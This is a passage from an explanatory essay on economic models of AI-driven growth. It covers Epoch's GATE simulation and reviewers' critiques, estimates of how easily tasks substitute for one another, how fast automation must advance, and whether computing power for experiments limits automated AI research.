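The simulation starts in 2025, when the planner invests $25 trillion in AI, about 24% of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho. Most of that money has to come from consumption and ordinary investment, because AI earns little at first. By 2027 the simulated economy is growing by 23% a year. Annual growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. Full automation follows around 2035 or 2040.

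The investment figure has already proved wrong. Epoch itself estimates, based on what the major companies spent in 2024, that actual AI investment is about $200 billion a year. The planner's choice for 2025 is 125 times that and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate, a data-centre project that will take several years.

Growth of 23% in 2027 would also be unprecedented. Epoch AI puts recent world growth at about 3% a year on average. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports US growth forecasts from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in each group was 2.5% a year, although all five groups also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 2.5% in 2027, the rest of the world would have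 to grow by about 30% for world growth to reach 23%.

The gap between simulated and actual investment affects the dates less than its size suggests, because GATE makes fast expansion expensive. With the default numbers, spending $200 billion on chips roughly doubles the stock of chips within a year, while spending 125 times as much makes it about six times larger. Investment at actual levels would therefore delay the simulated takeoff by some years but not prevent it. A run that started from actual investment would be a better guide to timing than the default.

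Epoch AI warns users not to treat the model's output as Epoch's own forecast. The results depend on the model's assumptions, and the specific numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. The program improves the planner's choices step by step until it finds no better ones, and for some settings it can stop at a poor solution. Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result still appears.

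### Three brakes and what each one does

Potlogea and Ho agree that the default growth rates are implausible, so they tested what happens with three optional additions.

**Spillovers.** A company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit, because competitors learn from it too. In this addition, the planner chooses investment as if only a tenth of each research dollar counted. On its own, this barely changes investment in 2025. The low λ helps to explain why. A tenfold increase in money speeds up research by only 38%, so losing nine-tenths of the money slows it by only 28%.

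**Investor uncertainty.** The planner is no longer sure that AI will be able to do every task. Until AI can do more than 30% of tasks, the planner sees a 50% chance that it never will and that further training is wasted. This uncertainty and spillovers together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around 80 times Epoch's estimate of actual spending.

**Labour frictions.** This deliberately harsh case assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other work. The remaining tasks then get no extra workers, so they limit output more. When automation rises from 30% to 40%, the ceiling on labour input rises by 27%, compared with 48% if people move freely.

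With all three switched on, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. That is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30% around the time of full automation.

The result is less robust than it looks, because none of the three additions changes where the simulation ends. The second models investors who fear that automation will stall, but in the simulation it never does. If AI did stop at 30% of tasks, the outcome would be very different. The ceiling on labour input would end up 1.9 times as high as at the start, and output would eventually rise by about the same factor. With general technology fixed, growth would then fall to the rate of population growth, which is 0.25% a year by default.

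### What reviewers objected to

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for its realistic treatment of chips and software and recommended it for publication. He mainly criticized it for keeping the elasticity fixed. An AI system that makes experienced staff more valuable today might supervise or replace them in ten years, turning them from complements into substitutes. He also found the trade-off between training and running time unclear, because GATE assumes that more training makes hard tasks cheaper, while the largest systems generally cost more to run per unit of text.

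Golub would also like the model to include taxes and subsidies. Epoch's spillover addition assumes that companies do too little research, but Golub points out that companies also ignore the harm AI might do, such as political instability. Slower development might therefore be better for society, even if it lowered growth.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were harsher when they discussed the paper on their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell chose the most pessimistic values that the web page allows and still got growth of 10% in 2030. Fradkin set the model to require about 40 times more training compute before AI starts to take over new tasks, but the surge in growth moved only from 2027 to 2028.

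They also object that GATE uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks. Nobody has measured how easily tasks such as hedge trimming and bus driving can substitute for each other, and Benzell argues that an average would be misleading anyway, because most pairs may be easy to substitute while a minority of close complements accounts for most of the limit on growth. This criticism is stronger than asking for a lower average. At the same pace of automation, growth stays above 10% even with an elasticity of 0.3, but a few essential tasks that nothing could replace would limit output to the level set by how much of those tasks people could do.

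GATE is also weak on physical work. In the model, digital workers can do any automated task as well as people can, even without bodies or new equipment. But automating mines and building sites would mean replacing much of the world's machinery, and Fradkin notes that even the switch to electric cars is far from complete. Epoch AI concedes that leaving out these physical requirements makes some of the model's predictions unrealistic.

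Benzell's last major complaint is about the planner. He had advised Epoch to let users set the saving rate, because governments and individual savers decide how much the world invests without coordinating. Automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers. The failed investment figure supports his complaint, since it comes directly from the planner's choice.

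Potlogea and Ho reply that critics also fault GATE for leaving out AI research done by AI and progress in general technology, both of which would speed up growth. They question the value of adding still more bottlenecks, because at some point one may be "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". This warning is fair, since a modeller who keeps adding limits until growth returns to 3% has assumed the answer.

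But the argument applies only to brakes chosen for their effect on the result. Robots take time to build whether or not including that delay makes growth look normal, and modellers can check a limit on investment against what companies actually spend. Potlogea and Ho admit they cannot fully explain the investment gap. They read it partly as a sign that the world is investing too little in AI, but it could equally mean that investors know of obstacles GATE leaves out.

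They conclude only that near-certainty is unjustified on either side, such as putting a probability of less than 1% or more than 99% on growth above 30% a year by the end of the century. GATE supports this conclusion by showing that a moderate elasticity alone does not rule out very fast growth, but it gives little reason to expect such growth by 2027.

### Davidson's 2023 model

GATE's link between computing power and tasks comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, which built on Cotra's report. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, and when developers could afford it. Her median date was 2050.

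As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement and added the help that AI would give to its own development. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks. He then estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of those tasks to doing all of them. The model proceeds in a loop:

1. Effective compute determines the share of research tasks that AI can do.
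2. That share, the computing power available to run AI researchers and the computing power available for experiments together determine the research input.
3. An idea production function converts the research input into better software.
4. Better software raises effective compute, and AI takes over more tasks.

This puts full automation earlier than Cotra's approach does, because progress speeds up before AI can do everything. Davidson's model is also closer than GATE to the explosion models described earlier, because its AI performs research directly.

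The trends that Epoch uses illustrate how such a model arrives at a calendar date. Training compute has been growing about 100,000-fold per decade, and software efficiency about 10,000-fold. If both trends continued from 2025 without help from AI, effective compute would reach Davidson's median requirement of 10^36 operations around 2036. Each tenfold change in the requirement would move that date by about thirteen months, so Epoch's range for the requirement, from 10^33 to 10^41, covers about nine years even if everything else is certain. Slower growth in spending on chips would make the date later, and Davidson's feedback loop would make it earlier.

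These dates depend on the assumption that AI can do everything once it reaches a single amount of computing. GATE's paper lists this assumption as a limitation because efficiency and capability, which Tadepalli also separates, need not improve together. AI could therefore reach important thresholds earlier or later than estimates based on effective compute.

Davidson's 2026 paper with Halperin and colleagues does not rely on such a requirement. This avoids Cotra's uncertain comparisons with the brain, but the paper does not give a calendar date, which his 2023 model was meant to provide.

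## Whether automation can keep ahead of the tasks left to people

GATE, Davidson's 2023 model and the weak-links model all let machines take over more tasks as technology improves, while the six-year simulation fixes the automation shares after a single shock. At an elasticity of one, more AI labour keeps raising output even if those shares stay fixed. Below one, it soon adds almost nothing unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. Economists therefore need to know how strongly tasks complement one another and how fast the set of tasks left to people is shrinking.

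### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists rarely observe separate tasks, so they estimate how easily firms replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti cite three sources for such estimates. Gechert and colleagues (2022) survey earlier studies and argue for an average of 0.3, Young (2025) finds about 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a 2020 study by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

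All of these values are below one, but they imply very different gains in output. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at nine-tenths of tasks and everyone moves to the remaining tenth. Output rises 27-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, 100-fold at 0.5 and about 50-million-fold at 0.87.

Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. When wages rise, a supermarket can make more use of the machines it already has, for instance by selling more frozen food and less from staffed counters. It can also replace its cashiers with self-checkout machines. Only the first response depends on the elasticity between tasks, but both appear in the data as more capital per worker. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are therefore an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, which is why Jones and Tonetti choose a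 value at the bottom of the published range.

This affects other models, such as GATE, whose elasticity of 0.61 includes no reduction for newly automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu write that bottlenecks could block massive increases in output only if the elasticity is below about a third, which they think may be implausibly low. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 is below that threshold.

Jones and Tonetti are right about the direction of the correction, but they do not know its size. If an estimate comes from changes over a year or two, firms have had little time to automate anything new, so the elasticity between tasks may be close to the measured value. If it comes from changes over several decades, the two could differ by a large amount.

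The estimates are also a weaker guide to AI than to earlier machines, because they come from modest changes in relative costs and from equipment designed for particular jobs. The growth models apply them to AI labour that becomes thousands of times more abundant. If AI can learn most tasks, firms may respond to its falling price mainly by automating more of them. The measured elasticity between capital and labour could then rise above one, even if the elasticity between tasks stayed at 0.3, so past estimates do not limit how much work AI could take over.

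### Computers' falling share of income

Computers are a more direct test, because they have become far more abundant than almost anything else firms use. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of US private-business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

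If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, with an elasticity above one, the share should have risen as computing became cheaper. With an elasticity of exactly one, the share would have stayed constant for a fixed set of tasks and risen with each new task given to computers. The share has fallen since 2000, which is good evidence that the elasticity is below one.

The decline in computing's share is much weaker evidence for an elasticity of 0.3 in particular. With a fixed set of tasks and that elasticity, a tenfold rise in computing relative to total output would have cut the share from 4.3% to 0.02%. The actual decline was far smaller. Either the elasticity is much closer to one, or computers took over new tasks almost fast enough to make up for their falling price. At an elasticity of 0.9, the same tenfold rise would have cut the share only to 3.3%, even without new tasks.

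The second explanation has some independent support. Young found that the productivity of US capital, measured separately from that of labour, has been falling. Jones and Tonetti confirm this and put the decline at 1.0% a year for private business since 1950. Machines have not been getting worse, but as firms automate, they spread their capital over more tasks. Each task then gets less capital, and when tasks are complementary, this looks like falling productivity.

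### How fast automation has to move

Davidson and colleagues extend their model to complementary tasks. Whether an explosion is still possible then depends on AI's weight in labour input, which is the percentage by which labour input rises when AI labour rises by 1%. This weight always equals the automation share f in the bottleneck-free model, but with complementary tasks it shrinks as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

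Let θ be the elasticity between tasks, R the ratio of AI labour to human labour, and x the ratio of tasks left to people to tasks AI does:

x = (1 − f)/f

If AI labour is spread evenly over its tasks and people over theirs, the CES function gives

people's weight / AI's weight = [x · R^(1−θ)]^(1/θ)

More AI labour raises R, which reduces AI's weight, while automation lowers x, which increases AI's weight. Davidson and colleagues show that the weight stays constant if x falls at (1 − θ) times the rate at which R grows, and rises if x falls faster.

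Suppose, for example, that the elasticity is 0.3, AI does half the tasks, and there is as much AI labour as human labour. AI's weight is then 50%. If AI labour grows tenfold while AI still does only half the tasks, its weight falls to about 0.5%, and a further 10% increase in AI labour would raise labour input by only about 0.05%. To keep its weight at 50% after the tenfold growth, AI would have to do 83% of the tasks.

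The table gives the share of tasks AI must do to keep its weight at 50% as AI labour grows.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.9 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 91% | 61% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 97% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 80% | 50% |

The six-year simulation ends with AI labour growing roughly a millionfold in a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, AI would need to take over nearly every remaining task within that year to keep its weight. Even at 0.9, it would need to take over a substantial part of them.

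If the economy already meets the explosion condition, automation that reduces x fast enough is sufficient for an explosion, since it keeps AI's weight from dropping. It is not necessary, because AI's weight can fall for a while and still stay above the level the feedback loops need. With the returns to research that Davidson and colleagues use, an explosion across all four sectors requires a weight of only about 13%. But when tasks are strong complements, the weight can fall that far with little growth in AI labour. In the example with half the tasks automated, it falls from 50% to 13% by the time AI labour is 2.2 times human labour.

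An explosion is possible even if AI's weight falls to zero. People's tasks then determine labour input, but each task that AI takes over lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. If automation keeps accelerating until AI takes over the last task, labour input still becomes infinite on that date. Nearly all of the growth in this case comes from giving AI new tasks, and almost none comes from adding AI labour to tasks it already does.

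### What seventy years of automation would support

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means x fell from 2.03 to 0.23, or about 3% a year. Dividing that rate by 1 − 0.3 gives 4.2%, so automation at its past pace would keep AI's weight constant only if AI labour grew no more than about 4% a year faster than human labour.

This calculation combines two papers whose models match only loosely. Jones and Tonetti's shares are ChatGPT's estimates for all machines, while the condition counts only AI. In their model, machines are also much better at some tasks than at others. The calculation gives an idea of scale but is not a forecast.

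The next table repeats the calculation for the years since 2000 and for a much faster pace, with machines doing 99% of tasks by 2030. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts roughly this for the tasks that matter to growth. All rates are continuously compounded.

| Pace of automation | Fall in x per year | Growth of R it supports at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
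| 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 30% |
| 72% in 2000 to 81% in 2023 | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 81% in 2023 to 99% in 2030 | 45% | 64% | 90% | 450% |

At the start of the six-year simulation, better software and hardware would make AI labour grow by 147% a year even if nobody bought another chip. At an elasticity of 0.3, x would then have to fall by 103% a year (both rates are continuously compounded). Starting from 5% of tasks, AI would need to do 13% after one year, 54% after three and 90% after five. The required pace would rise further as the explosion sped up.

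The past pace of automation is far too slow to keep ahead of the tasks left to people, and at 0.3 the pace Bayesian Investor expects is too slow as well. Growth could still be very fast, because automation also raises output directly. But an economy with strong complements could not explode by adding ever more AI labour to the same tasks, as the economy in the six-year simulation does.

Automation kept pace with improvements in earlier machines. Capital's weight in this kind of model is its share of income, which was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. Better and more plentiful machines would have pushed the share down on their own, but new automation pushed it back up. The two effects roughly balanced for seventy years, but only because machines improved slowly compared with AI software today.

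AI might also speed up automation itself. Better AI software can add new abilities as well as more workers, so x could start to fall much faster as R grows. Whether it falls fast enough depends on how much of AI progress consists of new abilities. Tadepalli calls these capability gains and distinguishes them from efficiency gains, which only raise R. When tasks are complementary, the effect of efficiency gains soon fades.

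### Tasks that people keep for good

If people always keep some tasks, x cannot fall below a certain level. R can still grow without limit, so AI's weight eventually approaches zero and labour input approaches a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.3 and 1% of tasks left to people, that ceiling is about 720 times what people could supply without automation. Research effort also has a ceiling, and once it stops rising, diminishing returns slow progress and the explosion ends.

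At an elasticity of one, growth can explode even if some tasks always need people. In the six-year simulation, people keep 95% of the tasks outside software research, and growth still explodes. The assumption that people will always do child care or courtroom work can therefore prevent explosive growth in one model but not in another.

AI may be unable to do certain tasks, but people might also keep tasks for other reasons. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives several examples. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but when the company DoNotPay planned to use it to advise a defendant during a live court case, state bar associations threatened criminal charges. Governments are unlikely to replace politicians and judges. Some buyers prefer things that people make, and expensive buildings still employ doormen although automatic doors are common.

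Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, also raises the difficulty of making AI systems reliably do what their users want. If firms cannot trust AI with certain decisions, people have to keep making or checking those decisions, even if the AI is otherwise capable of making them.

Peter McCluskey accepts in Bayesian Investor that dementia care or professional sport might still be done by people, but he doubts that an expanding industrial economy needs either. This is a reasonable objection to models that require every task for every product. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so a shortage of nurses slows chip design as much as it slows medicine.

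Davidson and colleagues give each sector its own automation share, which makes the objection easier to examine. If AI did every task in software and hardware research, AI labour could explode even while people kept essential tasks in the production of goods and services, but those tasks would still limit output. The economy could have almost unlimited computing and too few carers. McCluskey's argument therefore works well for the growth of industry or AI itself, but less well for GDP, which includes health care and education.

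### Booms that end

An economy whose growth cannot keep accelerating forever can still grow very fast for a while. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish a growth effect, which lasts, from a level effect, which raises output once. If a large enough level effect is concentrated in a few years, growth in those years exceeds their 30% threshold.

They assume that AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over and that all other resources move to the remaining tasks. If people keep a fraction u of tasks, output rises by a factor of

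u^(−1/(1−θ))

The table gives this factor and the longest time that automation could take if growth is to average 30% a year.

| Tasks left to people | Gain in output at 0.3 | Longest time for 30% growth | Gain in output at 0.5 | Longest time for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 years | 4 times | 5 years |
| 25% | 7 times | 8 years | 16 times | 11 years |
| 10% | 27 times | 13 years | 100 times | 18 years |
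| 1% | 720 times | 25 years | 10,000 times | 35 years |

The time available for automation depends surprisingly little on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the gain from automating 90% of tasks by almost three-quarters, but it shortens the longest transition that could average 30% growth a year only from 18 years to 13. The speed of automation matters more. If automating 90% of tasks took forty years, growth would average about 9% a year at an elasticity of 0.3 and 12% at 0.5, both far above today's rate but well short of 30%.

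Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others. Infinite productivity is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. If AI added only nine times as much input as people already supply to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. In 2023, they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. They also have no good estimate of how many tasks would stay with people. According to Epoch AI's summary, leaving 25% of tasks to people could plausibly prevent explosive growth if tasks are strong complements.

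The gain would also be smaller if displaced workers did not move to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating nine-tenths of tasks would then raise output only 2.7-fold. If automation were very fast, the gain would probably start out closer to that than to the 27-fold gain possible when workers do move. Slower automation would raise output more, but over more years.

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests the same idea with a full simulation. It modifies Davidson's 2023 model so that automation stops permanently once AI can do a fixed share of tasks.

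| Highest share of tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output per year | Years with growth of at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 onwards |
| 99% | 81% | 2037 to 2100 |
| 95% | 71% | 2037 to 2084 |
| 90% | 60% | 2038 to 2072 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038 to 2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038 to 2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044 to 2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

The limit on the share of tasks AI can do has little effect on when the boom starts, unless that share is less than half. It mostly affects how high growth rises and how long it lasts. Growth passes 30% a year if the limit is 80% but not if it is 60%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's remark about the last quarter of tasks.

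The calendar years are less informative than the lengths because they depend on Davidson's assumptions about how much computing AI needs, and because the model puts AI to work as soon as it is capable enough. The essay notes that economic growth depends on deployment rather than capability. Delays in adoption would make the boom happen later, and would also flatten it if they differed between industries.

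In another set of simulations, AI can eventually do every task, but some tasks are much harder than others. Unlike the earlier simulations, these start with no automation today, and growth peaks at 109% in the baseline. If half of all tasks form a "long tail" that requires up to nine more orders of magnitude of computing, peak growth falls to 37%. Double-digit growth starts only three years later, in 2038 instead of 2035, but full automation then takes another 41 years instead of five.

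Charles Jones argues that growth cannot accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In the simulations, however, automating 60% of tasks is enough for ten years of double-digit growth if it happens quickly, which suggests that his claim is too strong as a general rule. At an elasticity of 0.3, output grows by about 10% a year as long as the share of tasks left to people halves every ten years and machines on the automated tasks are plentiful. His claim is more convincing if automation stays slow, because then only automating the last few tasks can produce a large jump.

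### How fast machines are taking over tasks now

Among these models, only Jones and Tonetti's has a long series of automation rates, but the series ends too early to cover the latest AI systems. The pace of automation already varied widely between industries. In retail, machines did only about half of the tasks, and when automation was slowest, they took over less than 1% of the remaining tasks each year. In software, that rate rose substantially over time, to more than 4%.

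McCluskey thinks this record does not yet show a break in the trend. In his view, AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, but these systems are not yet large enough to affect national statistics. If he is right, the automation rate should rise sharply in data from after 2023. His forecast requires a rate of about 40%, so an increase from 2% to 4% would not be enough.

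Much of the recent evidence concerns what AI can do in tests. Charles Jones reports in his slides that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. For physical work, McCluskey cites two research projects on robot dexterity, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. He thinks the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary engineering problems. But x depends on how many tasks firms have stopped giving to people, which neither the exam nor the robot demonstrations measure.

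In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Charles Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they are better paid. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and cheaper scan-reading can increase demand for the rest of their work. The example is less informative about AI that could also talk to patients, advise surgeons and take responsibility for a diagnosis. Jones expects that Uber drivers' wages, by contrast, would fall if AI took over their whole job.

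A better indicator would be the share of income that goes to computing. If AI labour becomes much more abundant and its share of income still rises, AI is taking over tasks faster than its falling price reduces their value. Computers' share of income rose in this way in the late 1990s, but not in the two decades that followed. Spending on new data centres doesn't show whether this is happening with AI, because companies build them in the hope of future income. To find out, we need to know what customers pay for AI's work and how much of that work people used to do.

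## Whether computing power limits automated AI research

Even if AI took over every task that AI researchers now do, the research would still need experiments. Someone with a new idea for training language models has to train a few models to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors published in September 2026, cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%.

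Automating more tasks makes up for a shortage of people, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of chips, which already do the computing in experiments. Whether computing power limits automated AI research therefore depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

### Researchers and experiments as separate inputs

The CES function can describe this, with experiments and researchers as the two inputs:

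research effort = [a · E^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is the computing power available for experiments, L is the work of human and automated researchers, and a is the initial share of research costs that goes to experiments. As before, ρ is negative when the elasticity of substitution is below one. Research effort improves software according to Charles Jones's idea production function, which has diminishing returns.

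Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers gains a million equally capable automated ones, but no extra chips for experiments. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its previous level. Experiments initially make up half of research costs, except in the last column.

| Elasticity | Ten times as many researchers | A thousand times as many | Unlimited researchers | Unlimited, with experiments at two-thirds of costs |
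|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first 9,000 extra researchers nearly double research effort, and the next 990,000 add only about 10%.

A ceiling on research effort eventually ends an explosion, just as tasks that are never automated do. If λ and β are both 1 and effort peaks at 32 times its old level, progress is back to its old pace by the time software is 32 times better.

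Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software would explode on a fixed stock of chips, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation used so far, the conditions are:

- With an elasticity above one, the return to software research, r, must be above 1.
- With an elasticity of exactly one, (1 − a) · r must be above 1.
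- With an elasticity below one, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

Even an elasticity of one makes an explosion much harder. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put computing at 59% to 75% of spending on AI research. If the share is two-thirds, an explosion requires r to be above 3. Equivalently, the need for experiments cuts the effective return to a third of its measured value, which puts all of their estimates below the threshold of 1.

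### Why the bottleneck-free model does not cover this limit

In the model behind the six-year simulation, chips contribute to software research only by running AI researchers, and there is no separate input for experiments. Davidson and colleagues conclude from an extension that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, but that extension is about tasks that people still do. In their main scenario, AI does every task in software research, so there is nothing left to automate.

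Adding experiments would change that scenario. Suppose experiments make up two-thirds of the cost of software research, and the elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers is one. A 1% improvement in software then raises research effort by only a third of 1%. Better and more numerous chips still help in full, because they run both the experiments and the AI researchers. With the other numbers unchanged, growth explodes only if the return to software research is above about 1.2, rather than 0.67. The simulation uses a return of 1, so it would no longer produce a singularity.

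Tadepalli also leaves out experiments, and he says his model does not show when a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could prevent an explosion. His finding that software explodes in 49% of simulations therefore applies to a world where neither shortage matters.

### Data from four AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu also made a first attempt to measure the elasticity in AI research. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

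Their method is the usual one for machines and workers: they look at how much more computing companies use per employee as it gets cheaper relative to wages. The equation is

ln(research computing per employee) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of computing)

with a separate constant for each company. The result is an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that automated researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

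Whitfill and Wu then try another version, in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. A company can run fewer of these as its largest models grow, even if it has more chips. To allow for this, they add the computing power used for training to the equation. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes.

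The opposite results come from the same spending history. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on it, which suggests that computing can substitute for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, computing looks like a complement to researchers, because its relative price and its share of spending both rose. The answer therefore depends on whether a useful experiment takes a fixed number of operations or a fixed fraction of the largest training run.

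Neither version is clearly right. If computing alone mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed completely. But the data on experiments are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at a third of its spending on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant. They warn that the frontier version in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

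Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks give similar results, but adjusting the price of computing lowers the first elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. They make this adjustment because, if better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the true price of computing has fallen faster than rental prices have. They call the adjusted results "qualitatively similar", but 0.89 is below one, the threshold in their theory. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be on either side of one.

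A better answer would need records of how much computing each laboratory used for experiments each year, separate from training. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organisations could afford the large tests. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates inconclusive and propose a cheaper method, in which laboratories ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

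### Forethought's case that the limit binds late

Epoch argued in a blog post that an elasticity of 0.7, the value one study found for American manufacturing, would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes that argument. Forethought calculates that research could become at most about six times faster at that elasticity, but does not know how Epoch arrived at its limit on efficiency. Epoch may have assumed that λ and β are both 1, in which case progress returns to its old pace once software is about six times better.

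Forethought doubts that elasticity estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only by a factor of about two. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI could supply cleverer and faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. If they are right, the elasticity must be above 0.5, because at 0.5 even unlimited research labour would only double the pace.

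Elasticities also tend to be higher in the long run, because firms find production methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But they might need experiments to discover which new methods worked.

Many of the possible ways to save computing power have no counterpart in a factory. Researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better, or stop them once the result is clear. Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, need few large experiments. Forethought expects laboratories to use whichever route depends least on computing power.

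Another of its arguments is that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a developer halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments. Both inputs then grow together, and an elasticity below one no longer imposes a fixed ceiling. In the six-year scenario with experiments added, the required return to software research would go back to 0.67 if the computing needed per experiment fell at the same rate as the computing needed per AI researcher.

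Better algorithms may not let developers run more experiments. If developers use them to build more capable models, near-frontier experiments also need more computing power, and their number does not rise. Developers could avoid this by using better algorithms to get the same abilities from less and less computing power. They could then run a growing number of equally capable AI researchers, at least until they needed to test a more capable design.

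Forethought also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used per training run has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's total stock has grown about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run falls by roughly a fifth to a third each year. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which Forethought takes as evidence that such experiments are not the bottleneck. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because staff at the leading laboratories also grew two- to threefold a year, and progress might have been much faster if the number of experiments had kept pace.

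The strongest reply is that small experiments might miss much of the progress in algorithms. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to 98-fold and eightfold improvements, so much of the progress would hardly have shown up in small models.

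Cunningham and colleagues give two explanations for this gap. Big gains may remain only in large models, in which case better algorithms eventually stop helping unless training runs grow. Or developers may have found improvements for large models because they were building large models. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

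Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so computing power has little effect early in a software explosion and a large effect later. The table supports this only roughly. With 1,000 times as many researchers, research speeds up 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at an elasticity of 1. With 100,000 times as many, it speeds up 20-fold and 316-fold, respectively.

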